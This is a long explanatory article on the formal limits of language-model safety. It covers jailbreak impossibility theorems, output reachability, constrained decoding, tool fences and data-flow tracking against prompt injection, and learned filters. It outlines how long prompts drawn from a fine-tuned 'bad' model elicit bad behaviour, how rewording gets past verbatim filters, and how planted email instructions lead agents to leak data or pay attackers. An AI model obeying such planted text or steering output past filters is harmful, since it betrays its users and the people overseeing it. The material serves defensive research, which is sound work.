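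In a conversation, the model's replies become part of the text. A refusal is evidence for the good part, so the user has to write more in total than in a single prompt, and the extra amount grows with the length of the model's replies.

A developer can also sample n answers and return the one that a scoring function rates best. This adds only (log n)/β sentences to the sufficient prompt length. With β = 5, sampling 1,000 answers takes a thousand times as much computation as sampling one but adds only 1.4 sentences.

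Wolf and colleagues say that their prompts also work against greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, because the prompts make the whole model behave like its bad part. This requires a further assumption, since the bad part's score is an average over sampled sentences and its most probable sentence could still be harmless.

They tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 (2023). Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of the chat model to express the negative side of a behaviour, such as disagreeableness, and used this copy as a stand-in for the bad part. As they gave the chat model longer prompts sampled from the copy, its predictions moved towards the copy's. Its behaviour changed after about three sentences, roughly as their fitted values predicted, and the default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

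The estimated β was about five times as high for the chat model as for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt needed to elicit it.

The test shows that text from the stand-in can change the model's behaviour. But it is weak evidence for the mixture premise, because the unmodified chat model served as the good part of the mixture when β was measured and as the whole mixture when the change in its behaviour was measured.

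### A model that no prompt can make worse

Flat, the hypothetical assistant from the previous section, has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt. In its simplest form, it ignores all earlier text, and each sentence it writes has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. A softmax network behaves like this if its logits are constant. Every text then has a positive probability, but no prompt changes the probability of harm.

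The theorem doesn't apply to Flat, because Flat isn't a mixture of the required kind. To see why, suppose that it were, with weight α on the bad part, and that the judge uses only the scores −1 and +1. The bad part's average score is negative after any text, so its next sentence is harmful more than half the time. It therefore writes n harmful sentences in a row with a probability of more than (1/2)^n, and the whole mixture does so with a probability of at least α × (1/2)^n. But Flat does so with a probability of only (10^-6)^n. It follows that

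α ≤ (2 × 10^-6)^n for every n

For n = 1, α is at most 2 in a million, and for n = 2 it is at most 4 in a trillion. Only zero satisfies the condition for every n, but the theorem requires α to be positive.

Flat makes a new random choice for each sentence, with a one-in-a-million chance that the sentence is harmful. Suppose a second model chooses only once, picking its bad part with the same probability, and then writes only harmful sentences if it picked the bad part and none if it picked the good part. Without a prompt, both models have the same chance of starting with a harmful sentence. If the prompt contains one harmful sentence, the second model must be using the bad part, so its next sentence is certain to be harmful. The same prompt leaves Flat's chance at one in a million.

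Even for a useful assistant, a positive probability for every output doesn't imply that each output has a prompt that makes it likely. Suppose a helpful assistant never gives harmful answers, and each of its answers is then replaced with a harmful one with a probability of one in a million. The assistant still responds to its prompts, but no prompt raises the probability of a harmful answer above one in a million. The example doesn't show how to build such an assistant.

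In intermediate cases, prompts can provide evidence for the bad part, but only up to a limit. If P₋(s)/P₊(s) is at most 22,000 for every prompt, no prompt can raise the weight of a bad part from one in a billion to more than about 2 in 100,000. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to some models in which β shrinks as the prompt gets longer, but the proof still works only if the total evidence grows large enough to outweigh a small α.

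### Whether real models resemble the mixture

A mixture is a reasonable first description of a model before safety training. The training text comes from many sources, some polite and some abusive, and a model predicts text better if it can infer the kind of source from the earlier sentences. Wolf and colleagues also found that LLaMA models represent positive and negative statements in separate clusters. This shows that the models distinguish the two kinds of text, but not that their probabilities have the form the theorem requires.

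After safety training, a model may no longer be the mixture that the theorem assumes, because training changes the answers to each prompt separately. In the earlier example of training with a KL penalty, the optimum multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 2 billionths. Suppose the starting model's probability of a harmful answer reaches 99% on some prompts but never exceeds it. The odds are then at most 99 to 1, so at the optimum the probability of a harmful answer is at most about 2 in 10 million for every prompt. This bound holds even if the starting model is exactly the mixture in the theorem.

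Real training does not reach that optimum, and real models are far from Flat. For example, rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of harm about 200,000-fold.

### A second impossibility theorem

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, use different assumptions to reach a similar conclusion about jailbreaking, which means getting a safety-trained model to give harmful answers by changing the prompt. They divide each prompt into a concept, which is what the user asks about, and a query, which is how the user asks. The attacker may change only the query. Their framework assumes that:

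- the concept alone determines which answers are possible in the real-world knowledge that the model imitates, while the query affects only their probabilities;
- harmful answers remain possible after safety training;
- by changing the query, the attacker can move the model's distribution over answers towards harmful ones by up to a distance d.

A model counts as jailbroken if its harm probability reaches a threshold p. The theorem, which has the title "Jailbreak is unavoidable", gives a lower bound on the attacker's chance of success:

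1 − γ_s × (1 − Φ(a + d√(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of possible answers, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and a grows with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The probability is over the models that training might produce, not over the sampling of an answer.

Some distributions of probability over n answers are so safe that the attacker can't push them over the threshold. In the formula, 1 − Φ(…) is an upper limit on the share of all distributions that lie in this safe region. The region is usually tiny because a harmful answer has many possible wordings, and most distributions put some probability on them. The factor γ_s is the highest concentration of trained models anywhere in the region, relative to choosing a distribution uniformly at random.

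Suppose the safe region's share is at most one in a billion. If γ_s is 10, the attacker succeeds with probability at least 0.99999999. But training that always produced a model in the safe region would have a γ_s of at least a billion, and the lower bound on the attacker's success probability would then be zero or less. The theorem therefore applies to training that lands in the safe region only slightly more often than chance, and gives no useful bound for training that reliably reaches it.

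Su and colleagues also assume the attacker's power, d, rather than deriving it from how a network responds to prompts. For Flat, d is zero because changing the query has no effect. With a threshold of one in a thousand, Flat is never jailbroken, even though harmful answers remain possible.

Su and colleagues also used their analysis to change safety training. For harmful requests, their modified KL penalty keeps the new model close to the starting model's answers to a safer version of the request. Compared with ordinary direct preference optimisation, this lowered the average attack success rate from 42% to 37% on one set of tests and from 28% to 21% on another. The general helpfulness score fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6.

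### Which outputs some input can reach

Other results concern which outputs a network can produce for at least one input, whatever their probability. A function is called surjective if every possible output is produced by some input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that transformers of the kind used in GPT models are almost always surjective when their inputs can be any lists of real numbers.

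The proof relies on a common design in which each layer adds a correction to its input:

g(x) = x + f(N(x))

The function N rescales x to a limited size, so the size of the correction f(N(x)) can't exceed some number M. If x is a single number, g(x) is always within M of x. As x goes from very negative to very positive, g(x) does too, and because g is continuous, it passes through every value in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to lists of numbers. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, and training can't change that, because the proof works for any finite weights.

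Jiang and Haghtalab tested this on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from newspaper articles published in 2025, long after the model was trained, and 25 strings of random words. They found an input that produced each of the 45. A model's producing a text therefore doesn't prove that the text was in its training data.

However, a user can't send arbitrary lists of numbers, because a prompt consists of tokens and each token has a fixed list. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore say that their theorems don't apply directly to prompts. They also prove that some pairs of outputs are impossible for a network that feeds its own output back in as its next input, because the second output always lies within a fixed distance of the first.

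Short token prompts cannot reliably elicit most long answers, because there are far more answers than prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^100 prompts of up to 20 tokens and 10^500 answers of exactly 100 tokens. Greedy decoding gives one answer to each prompt, so these prompts can produce at most about one in 10^400 of the answers. The same limit applies to answers that sampling produces more than half the time, since each prompt can have at most one such answer. Some of the answers within this limit may still be harmful, and an attacker usually doesn't need one exact wording.

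In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of a reachable set, from control theory, to token prompts. In their tests, an output is reachable if some prompt of at most k tokens, placed before a fixed piece of text, makes greedy decoding produce it. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token come next after each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages.

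| Target token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | At least 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | At least 85% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking (Falcon-7b) | 46% |

The first row used all 5,000 passages, and the second used only 25. All three models (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b) reached the first two figures.

Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens for which the search found a prompt, the length needed had little relation to the token's original rank. This doesn't conflict with the formula of Wolf and colleagues, which gives longer prompts for rarer behaviour, because that formula applies to whole sentences and gives only a sufficient length, so shorter prompts may also work.

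The 54% of targets that the search missed may or may not be reachable. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10^48 ten-token prompts, and a search can try only a tiny fraction of them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that a model can lack the capacity to predict every token, so some tokens may be impossible to reach. The earlier section on greedy decoding described such tokens, which are rare in practice.

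Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single self-attention layer (the attention step mentioned earlier). If the fixed text alone pushes the layer's output away from the desired direction by more than k times a constant, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The constant depends on the weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the input lists. Longer prompts therefore leave fewer outputs provably out of reach. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes the theorem and prompt searches as complementary, because searches find outputs that are reachable and the theorem rules some others out. But the theorem covers only one layer, so it isn't enough to prove that a whole model will never give a harmful answer.

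### Shorter prompts and changes inside the model

Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model. With log 1/α = 30 and β = 5, their formula gives seven sentences as a sufficient length, so their result does not cover a system that accepts only three. That system might still be vulnerable, because a shorter prompt may also work. Such a short limit would also prevent users from asking about a document or having a long conversation.

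Developers can also steer a model while it writes, by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal values to push it towards better behaviour. Wolf and colleagues leave such methods out of their analysis but recommend them as a possible defence. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) finds that steering can guarantee good behaviour under the conditions of its own framework, but makes the model less helpful. The improvement in behaviour grows in proportion to the size of the added numbers, while the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of that size, so small changes give the most improvement relative to the helpfulness lost.

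Steering works as a defence only if it breaks one of the theorem's premises, for example by keeping the bad part of the mixture from behaving badly. Changing the model isn't enough, because a network with a fixed steering rule still assigns fixed probabilities to the text after each prompt, and the theorem would apply if those probabilities formed a mixture of the required kind.

### The cost of finding the prompt

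A proof that a harmful prompt exists doesn't make it easy to find. Suppose a model, like Spike in the previous section, has a single harmful prompt, which is a string of ten random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 such strings, so an outsider who can only guess has almost no chance of finding it, but someone who planted it during training could use it at once.

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues is more constructive, because most sufficiently long texts from the bad part work as prompts if the evidence doesn't vary too much. With β = 20, σ² = 50 and the range of α they estimated, at least 90% of five-sentence texts from the bad part work. But the attacker needs a source of such text, and the bad part isn't available separately. The Llama 2 test suggests that an imperfect substitute can be enough, at least for mild behaviours in a model from 2023.

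Jiang and Haghtalab doubt that computational difficulty offers much protection. Even if finding an input is extremely hard in the worst case, an attacker only needs to succeed in some cases, and people have found many jailbreaks. The low success rates against some of the 2026 models described earlier suggest that the search has become harder, though those rates cover only the attacks testers tried.

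The attacker's knowledge matters too. A program that copies its input is surjective, but it gives its user no new information. Similarly, if attackers must know a harmful text in full before they can find a prompt that produces it, the model gives them no new information, although the text could still harm other readers. Jiang and Haghtalab leave open how much of the output an attacker needs to know in advance.

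This is less of an obstacle with robots. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observations can make one common type of control network carry it out. A person who wants a drone to hit something may already know the path it must take. The inputs are also real numbers, as the theorem requires, although a physical camera or sensor can't produce every input the proof allows.

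## Rule-based filters and constrained decoding

An adversarial prompt can make a rare answer likely, but it can't elicit an answer whose probability is exactly zero. Top-k and nucleus sampling give some tokens zero probability, but they select those tokens by rank and probability, so another prompt can make a removed token possible again. Constrained decoding instead selects by content, giving zero probability at each step to every token that would break a fixed rule about the text.

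Engineers mostly use constrained decoding to control format. If a program needs an answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, one misplaced bracket can make the program fail. The same technique can keep chosen strings out of a model's answers.

### From a rule to a mask

Suppose an office assistant's instructions contain the door code 4471, and the assistant must never write those four digits in a row. The software turns this rule into an automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and character. The state records how many of the code's opening digits the text currently ends with.

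| State | Text so far ends with | Next character and new state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none of the code | 4 leads to 1, anything else to 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 leads to 2, anything else to 0 |
| 2 | 44 | 7 leads to 3, 4 to 2, anything else to 0 |
| 3 | 447 | 1 breaks the rule, 4 leads to 1, anything else to 0 |

A token can contain several characters, so the software runs each character through the table. In state 2, the token "7" is allowed, but "71" is not, because it would complete the code. As *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) explains, each token is a fixed string of bytes, so a given state and token always lead to the same next state. The software can therefore work out the list of tokens each state allows, called a mask. It then sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity before the softmax.

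Some rules require more memory than a fixed set of states can provide. To check that the brackets in a JSON answer match, the software also keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses a parser, a program that analyses the structure of text, to find the allowed tokens at each step. The method works with both greedy decoding and sampling, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

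### Why the probability is zero for every prompt

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that masking works for any rule in the form of a context-free grammar, a type of grammar that can describe nested structures. For the door code, the proof has three steps:

1. Take any text that contains 4471. One of its tokens is the first to complete the code.
2. The automaton has read everything before that token, so it is in the correct state, and the mask gives the token a probability of exactly zero.
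3. The probability of the text is a product that includes this zero, so it is zero. The same is true of every other text that contains the code, and a sum of zeros is zero.

The proof doesn't depend on the logits, and the prompt can affect the answer only through the logits. If the harmful set consists of the texts that contain 4471, h(x) = 0 for every prompt x, including hostile ones. This zero-probability guarantee holds at any temperature, with any weights and over unlimited use.

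At least one token must remain for the sampler to choose. If top-k sampling runs before the mask and keeps only tokens that the mask forbids, none are left. Applying the mask first avoids this.

### Dead ends and looking ahead

Under the door-code rule, the model can always finish a valid answer, because the answer can end at any point. With a format rule, the model can reach a point where no valid ending is possible. Suppose an answer must be a number in quotation marks, each character is one token, and the limit is four tokens. After the opening mark and two digits, the only valid next token is the closing mark. A mask that checked only the text so far would also allow a third digit, and the answer would then reach the limit without its closing mark.

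The software therefore has to look ahead. Alpay and Senturk call a state "live" if some continuation from it produces a complete, valid text, and their mask allows only tokens that lead to live states. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) also accounts for the length limit. Its algorithm works backwards from valid endings to find which states can still reach one within the remaining tokens.

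Without a length check, Alpay and Senturk's proof covers only answers that reach the end token. The model could keep adding digits until the system cuts it off. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) likewise says that its guarantee doesn't cover whether a generated program ends or means the right thing. Failing to finish matters less for a ban, since an unfinished text that doesn't contain the code still satisfies it.

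### Masking compared with resampling

A system can also enforce a rule by letting the model write a whole answer, discarding it if it breaks the rule, and trying again. Banned texts still have probability zero, provided the system returns a fixed refusal if it runs out of attempts. But the permitted answers have different probabilities than under constrained decoding.

Suppose an answer starts with A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1. After A, a banned token has probability 0.99 and a permitted one has probability 0.01. After B, every token is permitted.

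| Answer | Plain sampling | Masking | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the banned token | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then the permitted token | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.083 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.917 |

Masking leaves A's probability at 0.9, because A doesn't break the rule. It then removes the banned token and gives all of its probability to the permitted one. Resampling discards 89.1% of answers, so A's share of the rest is 0.009 / 0.109, or about 0.083. Getting a permitted answer takes about nine attempts on average.

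The difference between masking and resampling can matter for safety. Suppose A is "The code is", the banned token is "4471", and the permitted token begins "four four seven one". Plain sampling and masking both reveal the code 90% of the time, because masking only changes how the assistant writes it. Resampling reveals it about 8% of the time. When a rule misses some ways of causing the harm, masking can make the model more likely to use them.

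*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get the resampling probabilities while generating one token at a time. The software multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely after that token, would produce a valid text, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. In the example, A gets 0.9 × 0.01 and B gets 0.1 × 1, which rescale to 0.083 and 0.917. Computing this chance exactly for a real model is infeasible because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations.

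They also found a large distortion in practice. They prompted the open model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. With masking, only 30% of the answers ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then allowed only 00000, an answer the model would almost never have produced without the mask.

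Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers the weights of the earlier tokens accordingly. In the example with A and B, one sample that starts with A is enough to correct A's weight. Park and colleagues prove that the weights approach the exact values as the number of samples grows. But *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can correct for it, so ASAp is about as slow as resampling when there are many possible errors.

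Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, do most of this work in advance. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 unconstrained answers and train a small model to predict, from the parser's state and the next token, whether an answer will turn out valid. On average, the KL divergence from the target distribution was four to five times lower than with masking. The method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The correction only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so everything the mask excludes still has probability zero.

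*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to get higher rewards with the mask in place. This could improve permitted answers, but neither this training nor a better correction determines which texts the software should ban.

### When the banned text has other forms

A ban has to apply to the text, not to particular tokens, because a model may produce the same text from different tokens. For example, it may write 4471 as one token, as "44" and "71", or as four separate digits. Alpay and Senturk's rule covers all of these because it applies to the characters that the tokens spell out.

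A ban on the string "4471" doesn't cover "4-4-7-1", the same number in words or in another language, or an encoding that a reader can reverse. An engineer can add any of these forms to the rule, and the mask will exclude them exactly. But no list of forms can be complete, because any answer that lets the user work out the code reveals it. Broader rules also block more harmless text, and even the original ban would stop the assistant from quoting order number 44712.

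Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, demonstrated this problem with training data that models had memorised. Their filter blocked every exact copy, but the models still leaked the content. Prompts that asked for small changes of style easily got around the filter, and sometimes the original prompts did too. If ten words in a passage each have one good substitute, the passage has 1,024 versions, and a ban on exact copies of the whole passage blocks only one. The 2026 work on near-verbatim extraction mentioned earlier therefore addresses a risk that a test for exact copies would miss.

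A list of permitted outputs gives much stronger protection than a list of banned ones. If the assistant can answer only "yes" or "no", every spelling of the code has probability zero. However, a series of answers can still reveal the code. A user who starts by asking whether it is above 5,000, then halves the remaining range with each question, needs at most 14 truthful answers to find it.

### Which tools an agent may use

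Rules work better for agents because agents act by calling software tools. A tool call has a fixed format, with a name and a list of arguments, and a program outside the model carries it out. A rule can therefore apply to the action rather than to the many ways of describing it. If an agent has no access to an email tool, no prompt can make it send an email through that tool.

But useful agents need powerful tools. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) considers an agent that looks up its user's account number, reads an email and writes a summary. If the email contains a planted instruction and the agent can also open web pages, the agent may send the account number to an attacker's site. Dongol proposes a "fence" that withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email.

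Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that a fence prevents such leaks if it withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call and never gives any of them back. The proof compares the agent with one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys planted instructions. If an attacker can't distinguish two values of the user's data by sending ordinary content to the comparison agent, the fence prevents the attacker from using planted instructions to distinguish them.

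The theorem covers any pattern of obedience in which each planted instruction triggers one call and the timing doesn't depend on the user's secrets or the monitor's decisions, so it holds however likely the model is to obey. But the fence must be in place before the agent reads any untrusted text, because otherwise the model can make a harmful call first.

The standard is weaker than it may sound. Suppose the agent's normal task is to tell a correspondent whether a guess at a secret number is right. The correspondent can already distinguish any two numbers by guessing one of them, so a planted instruction that makes the agent reveal the whole number doesn't count as a new leak. The theorem also doesn't cover actions that cause harm without leaking data, or agents that choose each step as they go. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call meets the standard, so task completion has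 to be measured separately.

### Tracking where data came from

Withdrawing tools doesn't work for an agent that has to send a reply after reading an email. Data-flow rules instead allow or block each tool call according to where its data came from. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a program, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Separate software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, while completing about as many tasks as other designs.

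Microsoft's FIDES labels every piece of data by how secret it is and how far to trust it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how these labels spread. Once the model reads an untrusted email, everything it does next counts as influenced by that email, and a policy can block the model from sending messages outside the company.

To avoid blocking too much, FIDES can store the email under a name such as "text1". The main model can pass "text1" to another tool without reading the email. If the task requires information from the email, a second model without tools reads it, and constrained decoding restricts that model's answer to a format such as yes or no.

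With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design compared, including FIDES, so the protection comes from the checks and not from the models themselves. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

Stricter rules can have much greater drawbacks. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends data-flow tracking to agents that remember earlier requests. In the paper's example, an agent saves an invoice on Monday, and the user asks the agent to pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice, the agent could follow its plan perfectly and still pay the wrong person. SPA keeps the invoice's "untrusted" label overnight and rejects the payment.

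With these checks, attacks on SPA succeeded 0.0% of the time in AgentDojo and 0.2% of the time in a version with several requests in a row. But the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0% in the first test and from 62.5% to 35.3% in the second. SPA also rejects many legitimate tasks, such as paying a genuine invoice, because they require the agent to act on information from outsiders.

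### Rules about the order of actions

Other rules concern sequences of actions, such as "check the customer's identity before showing an order". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces such rules exactly. Agent-C keeps a record of all tool calls so far. When the model proposes another, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. A program called a solver then checks whether any continuation could satisfy all the formulas. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

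Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. As with text, the model can reach a dead end. For example, a rule may require the agent to close every file it opens, and the model may never find a compliant continuation even if one exists. Agent-C then ends the session with an error, which doesn't count as compliance in the proof.

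Tests of Agent-C simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In 17 of the shop scenarios, a user tried to get the agent to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed.

| Model and test | Without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | 80.5% |
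| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 25.5% | 53.3% |

The agents did better with the rules than without them, unlike in SPA. One reason is that the unrestricted models often broke the rules, and a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed them. Another is that Agent-C lets the model try a different call. SPA never asks its model to revise a rejected plan, because an attacker might exploit the feedback.

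The definition of harm also favours Agent-C. An agent counts as harmful only if it breaks a rule and achieves the user's harmful goal, so an agent that always follows the rules will have a harm rate of zero, even if it causes harm that the rules allow.

With open models, Agent-C can go back partway through a call and regenerate only the faulty part, but with closed models it has to discard the whole response. Kamath and colleagues tried both methods with Qwen3-8B in the shop test. Both gave perfect compliance, but the model completed 42.1% of tasks with partial regeneration and 36.5% when Agent-C discarded whole responses.

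### The control-barrier proposal

In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (2025), Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada propose a guarantee based on control engineering. A control barrier function b is positive inside a system's safe range and zero at the edge. For the drone described earlier, b could be 25 − x², where x is the drone's distance from the path. If the controller always keeps b from falling faster than a rate proportional to b, b can't drop below zero, so the drone stays safe.

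For a language model, the lists of numbers inside the network correspond to the drone's position, and the passage through its layers corresponds to time. A classifier scores how toxic the text would be with the predicted next token, and b is a fixed threshold minus that score. The controller adds an extra token at the start of the prompt and can change that token's list of numbers freely at each layer. These changes affect the last token through attention. According to the paper's main result, for almost all attention weights, some change to the extra token will keep the score below the threshold.

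The paper leaves the design of the controller to others and reports no experiments. The result also requires that:

- the network changes continuously, whereas a real one has a limited number of layers and could jump past the edge in a single step;
- the controller can push the extra token as hard as it needs to;
- the classifier's score varies smoothly and doesn't level off where the controller needs to lower it;
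- the network starts in the safe range.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that for any one state of the network, the steering works with almost all weights. The main result requires the same weights to work in every state, which doesn't follow. For example, for any fixed y, w − y is nonzero for almost every w, but whatever w is, setting y = w makes it zero.

Even a complete proof wouldn't give harmful texts a probability of zero, because it would concern the score for the predicted token, and a sampler can draw a different token. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes another control-barrier method, which filters out undesirable words directly. This is closer to masking and can produce probabilities of exactly zero if the filter removes words completely, but a classifier still selects the words to remove.

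### What the proofs assume

Each of these guarantees depends on the code that enforces the rule, the parser that reads the text or tool call, and the specification that states the rule.

| Guarantee | Code | Parser | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The sampler never picks a token with probability zero | The automaton reads the same characters as the user | The rule covers every harmful text |
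| Fence | Every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and attackers can't see denials | The monitor recognises every tool call | The fence covers every tool that could leak data |
| FIDES | Labels follow the data everywhere | The policy check and the tool read a call the same way | Labels and policies are right, and the user and tool descriptions are trustworthy |
| Agent-C | The solver is correct, and nothing else changes the tools' data | Agent-C and the tool read a call the same way | The formal rules match the written policy |
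| Control barrier | A controller exists and can steer the first token | The classifier reads the token that the model goes on to write | A low score means that the text isn't toxic |

The code that enforces a rule can fail even if the rule is perfect. As described earlier, faulty samplers have returned options with a probability of exactly zero. For a banned string, a simple safeguard is to run the automaton again over the finished answer before the user sees it.

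A checker can fail if its parser reads a call differently from the tool. If a call gives the recipient's address twice, the checker might read the first address while the email tool uses the second. The checker would then approve the call, and the tool would send the message to an address that was never checked.

Specifications are harder to check because policies are usually written in ordinary language. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into formal rules. Qwen3-8B complied perfectly with these rules and completed as many tasks as with the handwritten ones. But the test included only ordinary customers, so it wouldn't reveal a missing condition that only a dishonest customer would exploit.

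One of the paper's examples may have such a gap. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal rule checks whether the payment method is the original one or has a name containing "gift_card", but not whether the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool or another rule checks this, Agent-C would approve a refund to a stranger's gift card every time.

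## Filters that judge meaning

A fixed rule can ban a door code, but nobody has a rule that identifies every threat, scam or dangerous instruction. Companies look for these with learned filters, which are classifiers trained on examples to estimate whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. Learned filters can detect harmful content in wording that nobody listed in advance, but they also make mistakes.

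### What a filter lets through

Suppose the system replaces every answer that the filter blocks with a fixed refusal. The probability that a harmful answer reaches the user is then

h(x) × m(x)

where m(x) is the miss rate, the share of the model's harmful answers to prompt x that the filter passes. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it blocks.

Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in every 10,000, and a filter misses 2% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless ones. A million answers include about 100 harmful ones. The filter blocks 98 of these and passes two, so the probability of a harmful answer getting through falls from one in 10,000 to one in 500,000. It also blocks about 500 harmless answers, so only about one in six blocked answers is harmful. At 2.6 billion answers a day, the filter would pass 5,200 harmful answers and block 1.3 million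 harmless ones.

Because the softmax keeps h(x) above zero, a zero-probability guarantee now requires m(x) to be exactly zero for every permitted prompt. Unlike a zero from the softmax, this is possible in principle, because a typical filter compares a score with a threshold and so gives each text a fixed verdict. Such a filter could block every harmful text, but it is hard to prove that it does.

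The miss rate also depends on the prompt. An adversarial prompt can raise both factors by making a harmful answer likely and making it look harmless. If h(x) is 50% and m(x) is 40%, a fifth of the answers are harmful and get through, regardless of the filter's miss rate on ordinary traffic.

### Combining several filters

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The system's error rates depend on how it combines the two filters.

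| The system blocks an answer if | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| either filter flags it | 1% | 1.99% |
| both filters flag it | 19% | 0.01% |

Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful answers will together miss 1% only if their errors are independent. They usually aren't, because an answer that gets past one filter is likely to get past another. Suppose 90% of harmful answers are plain and 10% are disguised, and each filter misses 1% of the plain ones and 91% of the disguised ones. Each filter still misses 10% overall, but 8.3% of harmful answers get past both, not 1%. Adding a third filter of the same kind lowers this only to 7.5%.

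Filters that work in different ways can reduce this problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters, which include separate language models trained as classifiers and a "probe", a much smaller classifier that reads the internal values of the model it guards. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and one separate classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of two separate classifiers, and it used less computation.

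### The filter that refuses everything

A filter that blocks every answer has a miss rate of zero, so the claim that no filter can bring harm to zero can only be true of filters that also let useful answers through. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a filter "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output, "permissive" if it passes every permitted one, and "exact" if it does both.

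A sound filter can even be useful nearly all the time. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite list of texts covers, say, 99.9% of the model's answers. A filter that passes only the harmless texts on that list blocks every harmful answer, and it blocks a harmless one less than 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues point out that such a filter exists for every policy. It would be hard to build, however, because somebody would have to judge every text on the list correctly, and the list would be enormous, since long answers rarely repeat.

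### Harm that no algorithm can recognise

Suppose an answer counts as harmful if it contains a computer program that would ever delete the user's files when run. For any program A, we can write a program B that first runs A, with no access to the files, and then deletes them. B deletes the files if and only if A eventually finishes. A filter that judged all such programs correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

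*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem, a generalisation of this result, to filters. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide from a program's text whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none does.

Amer and colleagues prove that if every string is a possible output, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings are harmful. An exact filter gives such an algorithm. Given any string, the algorithm searches through prompts and random seeds until the model produces that string, then checks whether the filter blocks it. The search always ends because every string has positive probability. They also prove that if no algorithm can decide which strings are harmful, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings. If a filter were wrong about only finitely many,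 a programmer could make it exact by adding a table of corrections.

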